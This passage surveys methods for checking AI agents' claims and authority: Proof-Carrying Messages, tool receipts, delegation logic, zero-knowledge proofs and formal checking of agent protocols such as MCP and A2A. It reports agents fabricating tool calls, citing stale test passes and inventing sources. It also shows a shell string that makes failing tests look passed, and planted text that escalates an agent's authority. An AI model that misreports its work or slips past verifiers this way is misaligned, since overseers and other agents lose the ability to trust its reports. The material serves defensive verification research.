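PCM rejected 626 of the other lies and marked 76 as unproven. Of 83 honest messages, it accepted 69 outright and 12 as unproven, and rejected two. In both, A truthfully claimed it had reached a website, but the site had answered "404 not found" and the executor had logged this as a failure.

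The three existing checks, even when combined, let through half of the lies because none of them has a rule about which records support which claims.

The figure of 10 probably makes PCM look better than it is. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies. In the first round, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then changed the protocol to stop 13 of them and tested it again on a larger set that included most of the same messages. Ghosh also tested models of the existing protocols, built from their specifications, rather than the actual software.

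### Why the last ten lies got through

All ten relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five, A cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the suite had failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, A had written a file twice and cited the first version.

PCM can prove that the tests passed at some point, and B then knows this. B does not know that they pass now, because B could be in the same state whether or not they failed later. B also learns nothing if the records show no later failure, since A chose which records to send.

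B can refuse old evidence, for example by accepting only test results from the last ten minutes. That leaves less time for something to change, but something could still have changed since the test. For a file, B can do better by comparing the hash in the record with the hash of the file it has.

Ghosh also sketches two changes for a later version. In one, the signer adds the position of A's latest record to each message, and A has to include every record from the one it cites up to that point. A could then no longer hide a failure that its own log recorded after the cited record. Each extra record would add about one kilobyte to the message. But these records cover only A's activity, so they would not reveal that another agent had changed the code. The second change would help with this by having the executor record exactly which version of the code it tested.

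### What B still has to trust

PCM moves B's trust from A to the signer. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can send messages as any agent the signer serves, invent approvals and fabricate log entries. B also has to trust the executors. If an executor recorded an ordinary web request under the name of a program that runs commands, a successful request could count as a successful test.

This is still an improvement, because the signer has a narrow job and can run on a different computer, where the text that A reads cannot reach it. But the records do not show that A's request is sensible, or that A ran the tests that matter.

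*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's reports to its own user. The software that runs the agent's tools produces a receipt for each call, containing the number of results, key facts such as senders or prices, and hashes of the input and output. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the language model does not have. If the model claims to have found five emails and the receipt shows three, the software flags the claim.

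Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. The system caught 94% of invented tool calls, 91% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 78% of invented sources. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their individual rates average 87%.

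Receipts cover more kinds of statement than PCM, which recognizes only four types of claim, but their guarantees are weaker. The software links each statement to a receipt by prompting the model to label its own claims, which models did between 85% and 92% of the time. Claims not based on tool output were still correct 71% of the time, so it would be a mistake to treat unproven claims as false.

Receipts are also less useful between companies because they use shared keys, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. PCM's signatures avoid this problem.

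### Acting on someone else's authority

Records can establish what Alice approved, but B also needs to know whether A may act on her approval. Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for such questions. In it, people, programs and cryptographic keys can all *say* things. For example, a key says whatever someone signs with it. The main relation between them is *speaks for*:

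- If P speaks for Q and P says s, then Q says s.
- *Handoff*: if Q says that P speaks for Q, then P speaks for Q.

Suppose B believes that the key k speaks for Alice, and receives the statement "A speaks for Alice" signed with k.

1. k says that A speaks for Alice.
2. Alice says that A speaks for Alice, because k speaks for her.
3. A speaks for Alice, by handoff.
4. A says that a $120 refund is approved.
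5. Alice says that a $120 refund is approved, because A speaks for her.

If Alice has authority over refunds, B can conclude that the refund is approved. Without lines 1 to 3, B would have only A's report that Alice approved it. In this logic, B cannot infer "Alice says s" from "A says that Alice says s", because otherwise anyone could attribute statements to Alice that she never made.

But Alice has given A far too much authority. A can now approve a $5,000 refund in her name. It can also say that agent C speaks for Alice, and by the same reasoning C then speaks for her. Later versions of the logic limited "speaks for" to particular subjects, and PCM's *grants* are a practical form of such limits.

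A chain of grants starts when a person approves its exact terms, and this first grant lasts at most 24 hours. Each later grant can only narrow the one before it. If Sat(g) is the set of requests that grant g allows, and g₁ is derived from g₀, then

Sat(g₁) ⊆ Sat(g₀).

For example, Alice allows A to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and to pass this permission on. A wants C to handle the refund and asks the signer for a second grant.

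| Grant that A requests for C | Signer's response |
|---|---|
| Up to $150 on order 81, for 30 minutes | Issues it |
| Exactly $120 on order 81, for 30 minutes | Issues it |
| Up to $250 on order 81, for 30 minutes | Refuses, because the amount is higher |
| Up to $50 on any order, for 30 minutes | Refuses, because Alice allowed only order 81 |
| Up to $150 on order 81, for two hours | Refuses, because it would outlast Alice's grant |

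Suppose C gets the first of these. B will accept a request from C for $120, which is within both limits, and reject one for $180, which Alice's grant allows but C's does not. B checks the whole chain itself, so it would also catch a grant that the signer should have refused to sign. In the benchmark, PCM rejected all 11 grants that Ghosh had signed with the signer's key to imitate a faulty signer.

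The limits apply to each request separately. C could send two requests for $120, and both would pass, although together they exceed the $200 Alice had in mind. B has to track the total itself. In the current version, Alice also cannot withdraw a grant before it expires, so a short expiry time is her main protection.

### Convincing someone without revealing the evidence

PCM's evidence reveals more than B needs, including Alice's name and her $200 limit. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple example from Wang's slides, A has to convince B, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors without revealing which is which.

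In the usual solution, B holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind its back, and secretly either swaps the balls or leaves them as they were. B then shows them again and asks A whether they have changed places. If the balls were the same color, A could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

B learns nothing else, because it knew the right answer each time and could have written the list of answers without A. The general test for zero knowledge, as Pucella explains, is whether the receiver could have generated the whole exchange alone. If so, the receiver learns nothing beyond the statement itself.

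B could have made up the exchange but still finds it convincing, because B's local state includes the fact that B chose each swap in secret before A answered. Someone who sees only the list of answers can't rule out that B invented it, so the list is credible only to B.

Wang also works through a proof involving two networks, G₀ and G₁, that have the same structure. A knows a relabeling f that turns G₀ into G₁ and wants to convince B that such a relabeling exists without revealing f.

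1. A relabels G₁ at random and sends B the result, H.
2. B tosses a coin and asks A to show how to turn either G₀ or G₁ into H.
3. A sends the relabeling B asked for, and B checks it.

If G₀ and G₁ had different structures, H could match only one of them, and A would fail at least half the time. After n rounds, a cheating A succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2ⁿ. Each relabeling that B sees is random, so by itself it reveals nothing about f. If A answered both questions for the same H, B could combine the answers to work out f.

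The match is a mathematical fact, like the factors of 26,781, so K_B cannot describe what B gains here. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) therefore defined interactive proofs using what they called practical knowledge. They left open whether a formula about knowledge could capture zero knowledge exactly.

Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found such a formula. In Wang's account, they treat knowing a fact as being able to produce a *witness* for it, meaning something that proves the fact, as f does here. Let G_t^λ R mean that B knows it can produce a witness for R at time t with probability at least λ, using an efficient procedure. A proof system is zero-knowledge exactly when, for every true statement it proves, every later time t and every R that B can check efficiently, the following holds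 at time 0:

G_t^λ R → G_0^(λ−ε) R,

where ε is negligibly small. In other words, whatever B will be able to produce after talking to A, it could already produce beforehand, with almost the same probability. One half of the proof is short. If B can generate a realistic imitation of the exchange, it can do so at the start and apply its later procedure to the imitation. Like X_B, this notion of knowledge depends on what B can compute.

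Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that such proofs exist for every statement whose witness a program can check efficiently, assuming secure encryption is possible. A could therefore prove that it has an approval for at least $120 signed by an authorized manager, without revealing the manager's name or the limit.

This does not work if checking the witness requires outside judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an AI system that assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify the assessment without seeing the records, but verifying it requires a doctor's opinion of them. They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for all such cases, even with much more computing time. Roughly, the employer has to ask the doctor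 about the actual records, because otherwise the AI system could invent the doctor's answers, and asking about the records requires learning what they contain.

The doctor can solve this problem by signing each answer. The AI system can then prove that it holds signed answers supporting its assessment, without revealing them. As with PCM, the employer has to trust the signer, here the doctor, to sign only genuine answers and keep the key safe.

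### Proofs about a model's own computation

Running a language model is an ordinary computation, so an operator can use the same techniques to prove that a particular model produced a particular output, without publishing the model's weights. Chiesa and colleagues list systems that do this for image-recognition networks and large language models. They also list systems that prove how a developer trained a model, and others that audit a private model and its training data.

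Such proofs take a lot of computation. According to Basu, zkLLM (2024), a system for language models, is thousands of times slower than running the model, and zkAgent (2026), a system for agents, needs minutes per query and specialized hardware. By comparison, B can check a PCM message in about a millisecond, although A may have to wait a second for its records to become available.

A proof would show B that A's model wrote "Alice approved the refund" and that nobody swapped in a cheaper model or edited the text. Even if the proof took no compute to produce, it would not show that the sentence is true, because a model can run correctly and still output a false sentence, for example when its input contains a forged email. B would also need evidence about the input, such as Alice's signature on the email.

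Proofs of computation could be more useful for checking sincerity. If A's operator checks A's statements with a classifier that reads the model's activations, B has to trust the operator's report of the result. But the classifier is also a computation, so the operator could in principle prove what it returned without revealing the model. B would then need to trust only the classifier's accuracy.

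## Translating real conversations into formulas and checking them

BAN's rules apply to formulas, but the parties to a protocol send strings of bits. Before using the rules, an analyst has to rewrite each message as a formula that expresses what the sender meant. Logicians call this step *idealization*. Ramanujam and Suresh, in *Challenges for decidable epistemic logics from security protocols*, give a small example. A sends B a message that consists of a key k, and the analyst writes

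B sees (A sent (k is a good key for A and B)).

The message contains only k. The analyst adds the rest from an understanding of what the protocol is for.

That choice can decide the result. Suppose A sends B the message {k, n}_K, where K is a long-term key they share and n is B's fresh nonce. An analyst could reasonably read k in either of two ways:

- "k is a good key for A and B." B can derive that A believes this. If B also accepts A's authority over keys, B believes that k is good.
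- "A has k." The same rules lead B only to the belief that A has k, which is no reason to send secrets under it, because others may have it too.

BAN has no rule for choosing between these readings. Pucella calls idealization "somewhat subjective" and objects that it affects the outcome of an analysis but is not part of the logic.

Checking a derivation by computer guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms and premises, but not that the premises describe the protocol's messages. In *Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean*, Oltean, Macovei and Leustean (2026) entered a fragment of BAN into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They added BAN's rules as axioms and derived that, in the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, B believes that A believes n_B. One of their premises is that B sees n_B encrypted with A's *private* key.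 In the protocol, however, A sends n_B encrypted with B's *public* key. Anyone who has n_B can do this, and Lowe's intruder does. The computer check was more useful for the underlying general modal logic, where Oltean and colleagues found and corrected several errors in the published axioms and rules.

An analyst can avoid idealization by working from the runs of the system, describing what each party sends and under which conditions, without attaching a formula to any message. Whether B knows that k is good then depends on those runs. If A publishes k in a run that B can't distinguish from the actual one, B does not know that k is good.

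Ramanujam and Suresh take this approach with a deliberately small language. Its basic statements are that A has a secret x, that A sent B a message containing x, and that A received such a message, apparently from B. Operators for time and knowledge do the rest. Secrecy of m from an intruder I becomes

G(sent(A, B, m) → ¬(I has m)),

where G means "from now on, always". Putting K_A in front of ¬(I has m) gives a stronger requirement, that A knows the secret is safe and can act on that.

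The analyst still has to decide which runs belong to the system. Anyone can check that decision against the agents' programs, whereas there is nothing similar to check an intended meaning against.

### When two readers disagree

The designers of a key exchange agree in advance what each part of a message is for, but agents that write to each other in English have no such agreement. If A writes that Alice approved refunds "on orders 81 and 82 up to $200", the limit could apply to each order or to both together. Most current designs that need a formula use a language model to translate the English, so the model has to idealize every message, and it gets some wrong.

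A string can have two readings even when its format is exactly specified. Ghosh ran into this while designing Proof-Carrying Messages, where a receiver's verdict depends on how its software parses the evidence.

| String | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| `0127.0.0.1` | The address 87.0.0.1, because a leading zero can mean base 8 | The address 127.0.0.1 |
| `http://a.example\@b.example/` | A browser connects to a.example | A generic parser finds b.example |
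| `1e400` | Infinity | An error |
| `pytest $'\'';true #'` | One command, according to a Python library | Two commands, according to a shell |

The last string could let a sender prove a false claim. The shell parses the end of the line as a separate command, `true`, so the line reports success even if the tests failed, just as `pytest || true` does. A checker that relied on the Python library would treat it as an ordinary test run.

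Ghosh's remedy is a *strict reading*. Let R₁, …, R_k be the programs that might read a field, and let S be a set of simple strings, defined character by character, on which they are known to agree. Then

reading(x) = R₁(x) if x is in S and R₁(x) = … = R_k(x); otherwise x has no reading.

A claim that depends on a field without a reading is normally unproven. This matters for security because an attacker will look for the more permissive checker if two checkers can disagree. Two checkers that Ghosh wrote separately gave the same verdict on all 926 benchmark messages.

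A designer could try the same rule on English by having several language models translate a message and acting only if they agree. That would catch some errors, but models trained on similar text may misread a message in the same way, and nobody can define a set of English sentences that all readers are known to interpret alike. A safer design puts whatever B will act on, such as the amount and the order number, into typed fields, as Ghosh does. B then loses anything that does not fit the fields, such as "but check with me before paying".

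### What it costs to check knowledge

Once the messages have a formal meaning, a program can check claims about them, but the amount of computation depends heavily on the kind of claim. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for example that B never pays a refund Alice didn't approve. To check one, the program can examine each run separately and stop at the first bad one. For a knowledge claim, Pucella explains, it has to examine each run in the context of all the others.

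The Dining Cryptographers protocol has only 32 runs, because there are four possibilities for who paid (one of the three women or the NSA) and eight outcomes of the three coin tosses. In 16 of these runs, Betty or Charlene paid. Alice can't see the coin those two share, so each run in which Betty paid looks the same to her as one in which Charlene paid. These eight pairs of runs keep the payer anonymous. A checker that examined one run at a time could determine who paid, but not whether Alice knows it.

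*Model checking* means having a program test a formula on every run of a finite model. A model checker called MCK has verified anonymity in this protocol, using a formula about what Alice knows after four rounds. Pucella reports how hard such checks are in general:

| What the formulas contain and what agents remember | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Knowledge without time | Polynomial time in the size of the model |
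| Knowledge and time, with perfect recall and a shared clock, but without "until" | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with "until" | Non-elementary |
| Knowledge and time, without perfect recall | Usually PSPACE-complete |

"Until" allows formulas such as "B does not pay until it knows that Alice approved". "Non-elementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n, limits the running time. Perfect recall makes checking harder because the checker must distinguish all the histories an agent could remember, and 20 yes-or-no observations produce about a million possible histories. A language-model agent whose software discards old text does not have perfect recall, so it may be easier to check in this respect, but the analyst has to model what the software discards.

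These results are for models with finitely many states. In a cryptographic protocol, agents can open any number of sessions and generate new nonces in each, which makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Ramanujam and Suresh point out that limiting the model to a fixed list of nonces would make the list common knowledge, whereas protocols rely on nonces that other agents don't know. If the checker tests the formula only on runs that use the list, but lets agents consider all other runs possible, the problem is still undecidable. Ramanujam and Suresh prove that the problem becomes decidable for their small language if the number of simultaneous sessions has a fixed limit, even though agents still consider infinitely many runs possible.

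### Provers that use possession alone

Because of these difficulties, most practical tools leave out the knowledge operator and analyze only which messages an attacker can obtain and the order in which events happen. ProVerif and Tamarin are two well-known provers of this kind. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use on real protocols and cites formal analyses of 5G authentication, the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 and Apple's iMessage. According to Pucella, such methods can check the usual confidentiality and authentication properties quite efficiently against Dolev-Yao attackers.

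A tool without K_i can't express what one agent knows about another, for example that Alice knows the new key but does not know whether Betty has it.

This matters less because some checks on single runs establish knowledge indirectly. Suppose a prover shows that in every run, whenever B pays a refund, Alice has approved it earlier. Then when B pays, it knows that Alice approved the refund. B's local state records the payment, so B has also paid at every point it can't distinguish from the actual one, and Alice must have approved the refund there too. Likewise, if in every run Betty has the key by the time Alice receives her confirmation, then Alice knows on receiving it that Betty has the key.

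The reply is stronger for claims about what an agent does *not* know. Suppose A sends B an encrypted message that is either "approved" or "refused". An eavesdropper already possesses both words, so a possession check can't show whether the eavesdropper learns which one A sent. In such cases, some tools test whether an observer could distinguish two versions of a protocol. This test is close to the definition of knowledge because it compares runs, although the formulas contain no K_i.

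Pucella concluded in 2013 that, after nearly three decades, epistemic logic had several successes in defining security properties and "somewhat fewer on the practical front". Pucella also thought that BAN, though somewhat out of date, had attempted something nobody had really tried since. BAN's operators match the concepts designers use to think about a protocol, whereas later tools work at a much lower level. An engineer can therefore use a modern tool to prove that a protocol has a certain property and still have to argue informally that it is the property users need.

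### Checking the protocols of AI agents

In a June 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues applied this kind of checking to five protocols for AI agents, including Google's A2A and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Their method has four steps.

1. Extract the requirements from a protocol's documents, with machine assistance, and record whether each is mandatory, recommended or absent.
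2. Translate the accepted records into TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps.
3. Have a model checker search for a sequence of up to 12 operations that breaks a security requirement.
4. Where possible, replay that sequence on the real software.

Translation is another form of idealization, but it treats ambiguity differently than Ghosh's rule does. If a requirement has two readings, the model includes both, and the search covers each. This makes sense when looking for attacks, because somebody may have implemented the worse reading, but a receiver deciding whether to accept a claim needs the opposite rule.

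Zheng and colleagues ran 11 checks on each of the five protocols. Of these 55 checks, the protocols failed 35 and passed 10, and the other 10 did not apply. The team reproduced 12 of the failures in running software. Only some of the failures break a protocol's own rules. For example, MCP requires servers to clean the output of tools, but its reference software does not, and all five instructions the team planted got through. Many others concern protections that the protocol's rules never required, such as limits on how an agent in A2A may pass on its authority.

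They then combined protocols in eight pairings and found counterexamples to 30 of 43 requirements. In one, planted text enters through an MCP tool and reaches the program that connects MCP to A2A. That program then gives another agent more authority than anyone granted it, and neither protocol's log contains the whole sequence. Checking MCP or A2A alone would not reveal this. No protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing this, so it is unclear who should fix it.

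A pass in this study means only that there is no short counterexample in a small model. A counterexample shows that the protocols allow an attack, but not how often an agent would fall for it, because the formal model does not represent how a language model decides what to do. All the requirements are safety properties, so the analysis can detect that an agent exceeds its authority, but not whether another agent can know this.

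He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, check the conversation itself while it is going on. In their system, from May 2026, a language model classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, undermining or revising. An ordinary program then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and which still stand. Let Dep*(c) be the claim c together with everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, and let S be the set of claims in good standing. The next statement, c, is *grounded* if

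Dep*(c) ⊆ S.

In one scenario from He and colleagues, a team chooses a design based on three assumptions and separately decides who gets access. When one assumption turns out to be false, the program should flag the design decision and leave the access decision alone. The researchers prove that the program always finds exactly the claims recorded as depending on a withdrawn claim, and it does so without calling a language model.

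They also gave the map to five models answering questions about a stream of facts, over a third of which were later replaced. Accuracy on simple questions rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. In those tests, the program received the updates already in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from the text, the system still beat ordinary retrieval.

The guarantee covers only what the language model recorded, which may differ from what people said. Suppose Alice writes, "Approved, provided the tests pass," and the model records the approval without the condition. If the test result is later withdrawn, the program will correctly report that nothing in the record depends on it, and the refund will go ahead.

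The guard that Nasiri and colleagues proposed in September 2026 avoids translation errors by covering much less. Agents in their design communicate through calls, messages and announcements, but only calls, in which two agents pool their secrets, have an exact meaning. To define messages and announcements in the same way, they would need a language for the content, rules for who receives and observes it, a policy on truth and ambiguity, and an exact account of how each message or announcement changes what agents know. They leave these undefined rather than invent them.

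For calls, the guard can test more than which secrets an agent has. Nasiri and colleagues prove that a program can always decide conditions such as "a knows that b has c's secret", but their proof does not cover another level of knowledge, such as "a knows that b knows that c has d's secret". They also show that assigning probabilities to the possible histories never changes the guard's result, as long as no history gets probability zero, because knowledge here means probability one.

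### An outside checker or the model itself

Nasiri and colleagues were responding to *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper by La Malfa and colleagues. It argues that builders of systems with several language models use the vocabulary of multi-agent theory but often leave out much of its content, including an explicit record of what agents know about one another and protocols for coordinating them.

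The guard and the dependency map are attempts to supply what is missing, on the assumption that this criticism is correct. One could also argue that agents don't need an explicit record. People rarely keep one, and a capable model might work out who knows what from the conversation. The agents that coordinated in Stag Hunt after exchanging a single word had no such record either.

In March 2026, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund tested in *Beyond Memorization* whether models can do this reasoning themselves. They used variants of the muddy children puzzle with ten agents, one played by the model. In the symmetric version, each child sees all the others, and a formula gives the answer. If the father announces that at least q children are muddy and in fact k are, the muddy children learn in round k − q + 1 that they are muddy, and the clean children learn a round later that they are clean.

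In the asymmetric version, each agent sees only a random selection of the others, and no such formula exists. A smaller example shows the reasoning required. Three children hear that at least two of them are muddy. Ann sees only Ben, Ben sees Ann and Cal, and Cal sees only Ann. Ann and Ben are the muddy ones.

1. In round 1, Ben sees one muddy and one clean child, so he knows that he is muddy. Ann and Cal don't know about themselves.
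2. In round 2, Ann reasons that if she were clean, Cal would have seen this and known in round 1 that he was muddy. He didn't know, so she must be muddy.

Ann never sees Cal. She needs to know what Cal can see and what Cal would have concluded from it.

Gabay and colleagues wrote 1,400 puzzles. Six hundred use settings found in many textbooks (muddy children, hats and blue-eyed islanders), and the other 800 use new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to hear whether they reached a final. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", where 1 is perfect. Always answering "yes" to the asymmetric puzzles would score about 0.38.

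| Model | Symmetric, familiar story | Symmetric, new story | Asymmetric, familiar story | Asymmetric, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (235B, thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference to the models' results on symmetric puzzles, so they had not simply memorized the textbook versions. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognized the type of puzzle and applied the known solution, which fails when the agents' views differ. Teams of AI agents are usually in asymmetric situations because each agent has read different files and received different messages.

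The scores don't show what current models can do, because much stronger models have appeared since. The test also required models to give the answer before the explanation, which penalizes any model that doesn't reason before it writes. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 got only 46% of the symmetric muddy children puzzles right and was not included in the main comparison.

Gabay and colleagues produced the correct answers with a short program that solves all these puzzles exactly. In the asymmetric puzzles, at least eight of the ten agents have the property in question, which leaves 56 possible arrangements, and the program eliminates those that don't fit the answers in each round. An agent that can run code could write such a program, though Gabay and colleagues did not test this. The program needs as input a list of who sees whom. In a puzzle this is given in the text, but in a real team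 somebody has to work it out from logs and conversations, and a mistake there would make the program's answer wrong.

Even a model that reasons correctly may not act on its conclusion. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly predict what a partner will do and then choose their own action as if they had not. A guard can better handle this because it checks the action just before it happens, regardless of what the model concluded.
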